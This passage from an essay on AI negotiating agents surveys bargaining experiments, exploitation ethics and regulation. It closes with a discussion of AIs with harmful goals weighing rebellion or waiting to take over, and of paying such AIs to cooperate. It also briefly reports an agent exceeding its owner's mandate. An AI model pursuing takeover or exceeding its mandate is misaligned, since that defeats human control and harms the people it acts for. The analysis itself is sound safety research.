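Bergemann and colleagues also found that training can change how firmly a model bargains. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 brought the number of deals back up but reversed some of the gain in share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which encouraged the models to close deals and didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from irrationally accepting a bad offer. Rewarding an agent for every completed sale may therefore make it bargain as if it were in a hurry, even when its owner has plenty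 of time.

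## Humans facing AI negotiators, and trial marketplaces

Two copies of a language model can agree on a split because they share expectations about what is reasonable. A person may not share those expectations, and may also see less reason to treat software fairly. In recent experiments, people were slightly less generous to AI agents than to each other, and there was little sign that the agents had a special advantage over people. Differences were larger in trial markets, where businesses gained a great deal by replying first and owners gained from having a more capable model.

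### An alternating-offers game with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka, most of them students, divide 100 points in a game of up to three rounds. The player who made the first offer also made the third, and if the other player refused that one, both got nothing. Each round of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the other player's by 0.4. Everyone played ten games, one of which determined their pay.

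In theory, the opener should offer 16 points and keep 84. An opener who reached the third round could take all 100 points, which would be worth 60 to the opener in the second round. The other player would have to offer 60 then and keep 40, and those 40 points are worth 16 to that player in the first round.

One group of 26 people played against each other. A second group played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received the rules and the history of the current game but no advice on strategy. A third group also played against GPT-5.4, but the points the model earned could determine another participant's pay.

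| | Against people | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, with a person who might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, but hardly anyone offered as little as 16. GPT-5.4 didn't follow the theory either, opening with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. In the second group, it earned about 52 points a game from first-round agreements, about the same as the 51 that people earned when they opened against each other. People who opened against GPT-5.4 earned more, at 56.

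GPT-5.4 also refused 41 offers, and in 40 of these cases its counter-offer would have left it with less than the offer it had just refused. This often happened in Ochs and Roth's experiment too.

As people gained experience, they became more willing to accept unequal offers, especially when the offers came from GPT-5.4. In the last five games, they accepted such offers from GPT-5.4 significantly more often than from other people. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with it. The growing acceptance fits Binmore and Swierzbinski's finding that people get used to a split that a computer keeps aiming for, since GPT-5.4's opening offer almost never changed.

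The jump in acceptance from 86 to 98 percent suggests that people are reluctant to punish an agent if doing so might hurt someone. But participants who misunderstood the payment rule could have accepted low offers to protect their own pay. The instructions mentioned only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and left people to infer that the same was true of others. Fu and colleagues report that participants generally understood the rule, but many said the rule had little effect on their decisions.

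Because the discount factors were the same in every game, this experiment isolates the effect of facing a machine but does not test what a more patient machine would gain. Fu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, many people gave up money to avoid bargaining with an AI agent. In another, human retailers negotiated with language models acting as suppliers, and the outcomes were mostly similar to those between people. The models obtained higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Fear of that risk may have weakened the retailers' bargaining, but they also had a harder calculation to make, which could explain the higher prices too.

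### People, models and calculating agents

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people with two kinds of software in a trading game. They put 216 people in groups of three and gave each player ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each of the other colours had a different private value for each player, between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both gain when the first trades a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. Each player could propose three trades and earned the increase in the value of their chips.

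The researchers then replayed the games with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. For each possible trade, a Bayesian agent multiplied its gain by the chance that someone would accept, and proposed the trade with the highest result. After every acceptance or refusal, it updated its estimates of the other players' values.

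The Bayesian groups achieved between 74 and 80 percent of the highest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54 and 69 percent, and Gemini between 42 and 45 percent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often gave more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other models usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and their counterparts often refused. Prompting the language models to draft several proposals and choose the best one made little difference.

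The Bayesian agents lost little when an offer was refused, because a refusal only used up a turn. A trade that would gain $2 and has a 40 percent chance of acceptance is worth 80 cents on average, while one that would gain 50 cents and has a 90 percent chance is worth 45 cents. An agent that always prefers the first trade is risk-neutral, so the Bayesian agents resemble the bold negotiator of the theory. But they also calculated far more accurately than the other players, and the experiment didn't vary their attitude to risk separately, so their results could come from skill alone.

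The game also doesn't show how much a Bayesian agent could take from a person or a language model, because the different kinds of player never played each other. The percentages measure each group's combined gain. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit the language models' tendency to concede. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-5.4, which almost always offered 40 in Osaka, looks much less generous than they do.

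### The first business to answer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. Assistants bought meals or building work for customers, and other agents sold on behalf of restaurants and contractors. For a customer who wanted, say, a particular dish and outdoor seating, the assistant searched a directory, wrote to some of the businesses, received proposals with prices and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues counted how often the assistants chose the first, second or third proposal to arrive.

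Assistants chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

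A separate test used three businesses that were identical except for their position in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The models could evidently consider options that they saw together, but they didn't wait for more proposals to arrive.

The choice rates alone don't show that customers were worse off, because an assistant loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. Another experiment suggests that customers did lose out. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, their total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants wrote to less suitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. The models may also have had trouble processing the long lists.

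This simulated market gives the clearest evidence about speed of all the trial markets, but the fast business gained a customer, not necessarily a better price. In the alternating-offers model, by contrast, a party that makes quick counter-offers can claim a larger share because its refusals cause less delay. The advantage in the simulated market also depended on a flaw in the assistants. If they collected proposals for a minute before choosing, faster automated sellers would lose their advantage over slower ones, although a human piano seller who replied after that minute would still miss the sale.

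No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on newer models, and the closest studies concern the order of options. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small open models picked the first hotel at least 88 percent of the time, but the other 23, including GPT-5.4, showed no such fixed pattern. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong preference for earlier options among AI shopping agents. Kireyev's models saw every hotel at once, so they never had to decide whether to wait for another offer.

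*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes a similar failure by a seller. Three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained language model pursued only the buyer with the slightly higher bid, missed another who could pay $40, and got 1.5 percent of the available surplus. After training, the model quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers and tracked which of them raised their bids. It sold for $32.50 and got 85 percent of the surplus. Training can therefore stop a model from settling on a partner too soon, at least in a simulated market.

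### A market for employees' belongings

Project Deal tested AI agents in a market for real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then traded on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and used one to decide which goods people actually exchanged. In that version, the agents all ran on Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

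Two of the other versions mixed Opus 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus users got prices about $2.50 better per item and completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. One employee's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, though even a moderate preference would be hard to detect in so small a group. The agents also traded different items in each market, which made a difference of two or three dollars per item hard to see.

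The design rules out speed and number of agents as explanations for Opus's advantage. The system gave agents their turns in random order, so a model that wrote faster could not act more often, and each person had only one agent in each market. General skill remains the most likely explanation. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Much of that difference came from the opening prices, which the models set before either had a chance to be patient.

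### Why telling agents to be aggressive did little

Some employees asked for a friendly agent, and others for one that would negotiate hard and start with low bids. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In Liang and Xu's experiments, by contrast, changing the discount factors in the prompts shifted the split between models by more than 30 percentage points.

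A discount factor changed the agents' scores, so an impatient agent lost points by refusing an offer, and its opponent knew how many. An instruction to bid low, by contrast, leaves the other side's position unchanged. A seller in Project Deal lost nothing by refusing a low bid and could sell to someone else.

Aggressive owners may also have sold for more because they asked for more. Their items sold for about $6 more, but in their interviews they had asked for about $26 more on average. When Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference in sale prices shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may remove part of the effect of aggressive bargaining, because asking for a high price is one way of bargaining hard.

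The data don't rule out a substantial effect either. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of about plus or minus $4. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers $3 an item, more than they gained from the better model. People also chose their own instructions instead of being assigned them at random, and Claude later read the interviews to judge which instructions were aggressive.

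This may help explain the apparent conflict with Imas and colleagues' experiment, in which people's prompts mattered a great deal. Those participants could refine their prompts for the sale of a single car, whereas Project Deal's owners answered a few questions about a market with hundreds of items.

### What a weaker agent costs its owner

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the financial cost of using agents of unequal strength for larger purchases in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models haggled over real cars, electronic devices and properties for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

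When facing DeepSeek-R1, a weak buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 would have paid in the same role, and a weak seller received 7 to 14 percent less. These are percentages of the price, so a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a shop pays $700 for a laptop it would normally sell for $1,000, a 14 percent price cut reduces its profit from $300 to $160. The average prices in this comparison were above $1 million, so expensive properties dominate the results.

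The agents lost nothing by delaying, and the weak models made mistakes, so skill again explains the gap better than patience. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in 12 percent of cases and sold below cost in 8 percent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. All these models are now old, and the stronger ones in the study broke such limits much less often.

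Some agents did behave as if they were in a hurry. Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept as soon as the price was within their limit, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this difference is automatic, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, an owner who wants a good price may do better by giving the agent a lower limit than by telling it to be patient.

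Other agents bargained for too long. Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues found this most often in weak models with low budgets. The buyers' persistence put no pressure on sellers, who, like the buyers, lost nothing by continuing.

### Walmart and its suppliers

Walmart began piloting Pactum's negotiating software in Canada in 2021. The fullest account is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, though it is not fully independent because DeWitt revived the project for Walmart. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20 percent of them had standard contracts that often involved no negotiation. Hiring more people to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

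Walmart invited 100 of these suppliers to negotiate with the software. According to the same account's figures, which ProcureCon Supply Chain reproduces, 64 percent reached an agreement, compared with a target of 20 percent, and the talks took 11 days on average. On average, Walmart saved 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms by 35 days. ASCM, a supply-chain association, later reported agreements with 68 percent of participating suppliers, savings of 3 percent and 2,000 negotiations running at once.

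Copying is the trait most likely to have helped, because the software made it worthwhile to negotiate contracts that nobody had negotiated before. On a contract worth $50,000 a year, for example, a 1.5 percent saving is $750, less than two days of a buyer's time at $400 a day. But because nobody had negotiated these contracts before, the results don't show that the software bargains better than a person would. Suppliers may also have agreed because they didn't want to lose a customer as large as Walmart, whoever conducted the talks.

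Copies of the software cost little to run, but Pactum charged much more for their use. Fortune (2021) reported two pricing plans, both with an annual licence of $120,000. One added a fee of between $600 and $6,500 for each successful negotiation. The other gave Pactum a quarter of the first year's gains, minus the licence fee. At the lowest fee per deal, a saving of 1.5 percent covers that fee only on contracts above $40,000. A fee per deal gives Pactum a reason to favour quick agreement, while a share of the gains gives it a reason to hold out for better terms.

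There is little sign that speed or patience put pressure on the suppliers. The negotiations took 11 days on average, which is long for software that can reply at once, and ASCM reports that suppliers liked considering offers at their own pace. Pactum claims that 82 percent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives the figure as about 75 percent. Walmart's staff and Pactum's experts set the targets and limits in advance, so any firmness in the talks came partly from them.

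The payment terms do involve the patience of the companies themselves. Suppose Walmart can borrow at 5 percent a year and a small supplier at 15 percent. Paying a bill 35 days later is then worth about 0.5 percent of the bill to Walmart and costs the supplier about 1.4 percent. The extension reduces the total surplus because the supplier loses more than Walmart gains. Both sides could do better if Walmart paid earlier in return for a discount, unless the supplier gets something valuable for accepting the delay, such as better protection against termination or the prospect of more business.

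## Whether designers should set these traits

Developers and owners can make agents patient or bold through prompts, training and steering, so they have to decide whether an agent should use the bargaining advantages these traits give it. A patient, risk-neutral agent resembles a good lawyer, who stays calm and gets the client the best available terms, but it can also resemble a lender who waits until a borrower is desperate. The weaker side may still be glad of the deal, as when a small supplier agrees to wait another 35 days for payment from Walmart to get a contract, even though Walmart could bear the wait more easily.

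### When a voluntary deal is unfair

In 1903 an English court considered the case of a tug master who had offered to help a ship in danger for "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed and was better off for it. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), the standard philosophical treatment, explains how such a deal can be wrong. Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when they consent and benefit. Wertheimer suggested judging fairness by the price informed people would reach in a competitive market, where nobody can profit from one person's special need. By that standard, if similar pianos sell for $550, an agent that gets one for $508 because the seller is in a hurry has paid the seller an unfair price.

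The test is hard to apply when there is no going rate, and the competitive price can depend on small chance differences in the number of buyers and sellers. In a one-off market with 101 buyers and 100 sellers, each piano would sell for almost $600. With 100 buyers and 101 sellers, each would sell for little more than $500. The fair price seems unlikely to change that much because one buyer has become a seller.

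Ruth Sample objected in 2003 that a market price can also be exploitative. Workers may be unable to live on the going wage, and she argues that an employer who ignores this fails to respect them. Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it involves domination, which means using power over a vulnerable person to enrich oneself.

Another objection is that the buyer had no duty to buy this piano. If it would have been permissible to leave the seller alone, it seems odd that a deal that helps the seller could be worse. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim, and Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend price gouging. But an agent that has decided to buy can choose between $508 and $550, and being free to walk away doesn't show that the two prices are equally fair.

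Patience is not wrong in itself under any of these accounts. The relevant considerations are why the other side is weak and what the agent does about that weakness.

### Need, fear and temptation

Suppose the piano seller loses 10 percent of their gain with each round because they need the money for rent. The low price then reflects a real difference in how much delay hurts each side. A quick sale helps the seller, and the agent didn't cause the hurry. Sample would still object if the need were desperate. The agent's conduct is worse if it deliberately stalls until the rent is nearly due. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers forbid tactics whose only substantial purpose is to delay or burden someone else.

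Exploiting a seller's fear of breakdown is harder to judge. The seller with square-root utility accepts $533 instead of $550 to avoid the risk of losing the sale. An insurer also profits from fear, but it takes over a risk the client already had, whereas an agent that threatens to walk away creates the risk that the seller pays to avoid. Still, the seller's caution is a genuine preference, and buyers are normally free to leave. A false threat, such as one based on an invented rival seller, is deception.

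The objection is strongest when the agent profits from present bias. A seller who takes $40 today and agrees to pay back $50 next month would have refused the deal a week earlier, and may regret it a week later. The nonworseness claim doesn't answer the objection here, because the seller, judging calmly, would count the exchange as a $10 loss.

An agent may be unable to tell a seller who needs cash today from one who is only tempted by it, since both ask for it. The agent could, before mentioning any sums, ask the seller when they want to be paid, or it could let them confirm the deal the next morning. A seller who needs the money for rent will still want it then, but one who was only tempted may change their mind.

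### Bargains that courts refuse to enforce

Courts in many countries can refuse to enforce an unconscionable bargain. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), an American appeals court looked for both a lack of meaningful choice on one side and terms that unreasonably favour the other. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court required unequal bargaining power and a resulting bad bargain, but not proof that the stronger party meant to exploit anyone. That matters for software, where intent would be difficult to prove.

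A court would almost certainly uphold the sale of a piano for $508, because the doctrine deals with gross unfairness in one contract at a time. If a firm's agents bought ten thousand pianos at $508 instead of $550, the firm would gain $420,000, but each seller would lose only $42 and none would sue over that amount.

### The case for permitting tough agents

A representative owes loyalty to the client, and an agent that secretly went easy on the other side would betray the person relying on it. Lawyers may keep a client's deadline confidential and understate what the client would accept, though they may not lie about material facts. An agent that hides the tenant's Friday deadline is doing something a lawyer could also do.

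The comparison with lawyers is limited, because their partisanship is easier to defend when the other side also has a lawyer, and the American model rules restrict what lawyers may say to people who don't. Loyalty to a user also doesn't always require risk neutrality. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines how designers should set an agent's attitude to risk to suit the user, and what limits they should impose. Most people are at least moderately risk-averse, according to a summary of the paper. A tenant who would hate to lose a flat has reason to complain if the agent risks losing it for a slightly lower rent, even if the gamble was good on average.

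Tough agents could also help people who bargain badly. In an interview with Kern (2026) for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Zach Shefska, head of the car-buying service CarEdge, points out that a car dealer negotiates every day, while most buyers do so once in several years. Shefska sells help to car buyers, but the gap in experience is real. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the competition between prompted agents, likewise expects powerful models to bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative.

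Finally, agents make possible some deals that would not otherwise happen, such as the small contracts that Walmart's staff had no time to negotiate. This is a good argument for making agents cheap but a weaker one for making them stubborn, because stubbornness only affects how the parties divide the gain.

### The case against

If the piano would have sold anyway, paying $508 instead of $550 only moves $42 from a seller without an agent to a buyer with one. The people who lose are likely to be poorer on average, since those who borrow at high rates or live from payday to payday have the most reason to hurry. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality. Vaccaro worries about the same thing if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources.

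People can't object to losses they don't notice, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a similar problem with prices set by software. In a 2025 study, 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. A dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket appeared at four prices between $3.99 and $4.79, and each shopper saw only one price. Instacart said its price tests were random and soon ended them.

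Tough agents may also lead other people to make their own agents more stubborn, which ends in delay and failed deals. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives some idea of how tempting it is to make an agent tough. In the experiment, 201 employees in six offices each gave away a book and let a Claude agent trade for one they would enjoy. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to care as well that everyone got a book they liked.

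The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the cheap Haiku model with Opus improved results by about six times as much. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, reports that some cooperative agents took a book their owner ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

If ruthlessness gains so little, owners would lose little by agreeing not to use it, and a race for better models is the more likely danger. But this result may not hold where people are under financial pressure or need a deal quickly, because the traders were colleagues exchanging books and lost nothing by waiting. The agents also knew little about what their owners wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that this lack of knowledge was the main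 reason the market fell short, which suggests that owners would gain more from a longer interview than from a harsher prompt.

### Remedies

Giving the seller an agent too is the most direct remedy. In theory, two agents that act equally patient split the surplus evenly, whatever their owners' deadlines, as long as each believes the other is as patient as it acts. But both may hold out too long, and a free basic agent may face an expensive one.

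Businesses may also refuse to deal with customers' agents. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon's store. The court reasoned that the user, who gives the agent its instructions, is the one entering the store. The case continues. Shefska thinks sellers should be able to check that an agent is authorized, but should need a good reason to withhold a written price they would give a person.

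If one company supplies both sides' agents, it could learn each side's price limit. A rule against passing these limits on would resemble the proposed settlement with RealPage, which makes software that landlords used to set rents. According to Candelon and colleagues, the settlement bars the company from feeding competitors' current private data into its models.

Requiring an AI agent to disclose that it is software can hurt the person it bargains with. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A seller who learns that the buyer is software may conclude that it can wait forever, and concede more. Making the agent reveal its owner's deadline would stop it from bluffing about how long it can wait, but a lawyer wouldn't have to reveal a client's deadline. Sellers would probably gain more from seeing what similar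 pianos have sold for, which would also make small losses visible.

Cooling-off periods work best against present bias. EU law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, and a US rule gives three business days for certain sales at home or at temporary premises. Both protect people who buy from businesses, so the piano seller would need a new rule. A present-biased seller who has already been paid will find it hard to hand the cash back, so delaying payment until the period ends would be more effective. But a delay would hurt someone who needs the money for rent today, so the seller should be able to choose it in advance rather than have it imposed.

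A right to cancel would also help a fearful seller, who could keep the $533 deal as a safe fallback while looking for a better one. But buyers would foresee this and might offer less or prefer sellers who waive the right.

Minimum reply times can remove the advantage of answering faster. So can batching, in which a marketplace collects offers for a set time and then shows them together. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed batching for stock exchanges in 2015 to end a costly race for speed among traders. Neither rule helps an impatient seller against a patient agent, because patience is still an advantage when rounds are slower.

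Another benefit of slower exchanges is that people can follow them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

Laws that limit the exploitation of vulnerable people come closest to addressing the moral objection. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Extreme poverty could count, but an ordinary person's weakness for immediate cash probably would not. It is also unclear whether an agent that offers a hurried seller $508 distorts the seller's behaviour or only responds to it. The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from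 exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, but it mainly covers selling to consumers, not buying from them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against practices that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the FTC could act on the ten thousand $42 losses that no court would hear one by one. For financial products, federal law also forbids taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests. That rule fits offers of cash now and costs later better than a low price for a piano.

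All these limits are hard to enforce from a single transcript, because a regulator can't tell from a low offer why the agent made it. The regulator could instead run the same agent against simulated sellers who differ only in how desperate they sound, and compare the prices.

### Anthropic's talks with law firms

Since the law leaves so much open, developers are making some of these choices themselves. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays the details, which come from unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It was considering uses such as haggling over goods, handling disputes with customer service and negotiating pay.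 Anthropic declined to comment.

One idea was for the user to sign a document, like a power of attorney, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how to make it suspicious of other agents without making it paranoid. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

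A signed mandate would settle some disputes about authority. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of what happens when an agent exceeds a general mandate, as arguably happened in Project Deal when one bought its owner a snowboard they already had. But the mandate is an agreement between the user and the agent's provider, and the other party to the deal has no say in it. It would protect that party only if the provider banned certain tactics regardless of what the user wanted, such as setting false deadlines or stalling to make a desperate seller more desperate.

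Anthropic's researchers have also compared agents with human intermediaries, according to Colliander. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. These measures would again protect the client, but a certificate could also cover conduct towards the other side, as professional rules for lawyers do.

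### Training AI to be risk-averse

Another reason to make AI less formidable is that it may turn out to have goals of its own. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AI to be risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power. Such an AI would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it had harmful goals, people could pay it to cooperate rather than gamble on a rebellion.

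Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it everything. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill suggest instead a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility can never exceed 1, so vast wealth is worth little more to the AI than a few hundred dollars. It would cooperate for about $394, or about 10 cents a day spread over time, even if it thought people were only 51 percent likely to pay.

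An AI that settles for so little is also a weak bargainer. If it negotiated for itself against a risk-neutral person, Nash's solution would give it 44 percent of a $100 surplus, 22 percent of $1,000 and less than 5 percent of $10,000. For an AI with its own goals, this weakness is the purpose of the proposal, because people keep what the AI gives up.

A client whose agent bargained this way would lose a great deal, but Forethought's proposal covers only the AI's own resources. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that make them take risks with the fund's money, and an AI's pay could work similarly. Suppose the AI gets 1 percent of what it gains for its client. On a surplus of $100, it has at most $1 at stake and gets the client 49.9 percent. On $10,000, it has up to $100 at stake and gets the client 44 percent. A commission rate that rose with the client's gain could restore the even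 split. If the training works as intended, clients would therefore give up little for the added safety.

Early experiments suggest that the separation may be incomplete. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to behave as if a description were always in their prompt. In the two Gemma models, the aversion carried over strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about a user's money. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing gambles that it should have taken according to its description. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could make an agent bargain impatiently, though none of the tests involved bargaining.

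Risk aversion also may not hold when it matters most. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse on small gambles and tested them on enormous ones. The aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly. These choices were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test how a model would respond to a real chance to seize power.

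In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that cautious AIs might take small payments, or do nothing, until a takeover was almost certain to succeed. The critic added that a failed takeover attempt by a bolder AI would give the world clearer evidence of danger than a deal in a laboratory. Thornley replied that developers could buy useful safety research and admissions of harmful goals from cautious AIs in the meantime, and that trying to catch a bold AI risks letting its takeover succeed. The critic still guessed that risk-averse AI would be preferable if developers could choose.

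Outsiders could also use bribes to manipulate an AI that settles for so little. Thornley answers that such an AI responds much more to an offer's credibility than to its size, and that developers can build a record of paying. Threats may be a bigger problem than bribes. With the suggested utility function, the AI would pay up to $91 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $500, while a risk-neutral agent would pay $5. An opponent that could credibly threaten the AI's own funds might therefore get it to concede far too much of its client's money. Keeping those funds out of an opponent's reach would remove that threat without making the AI bolder.
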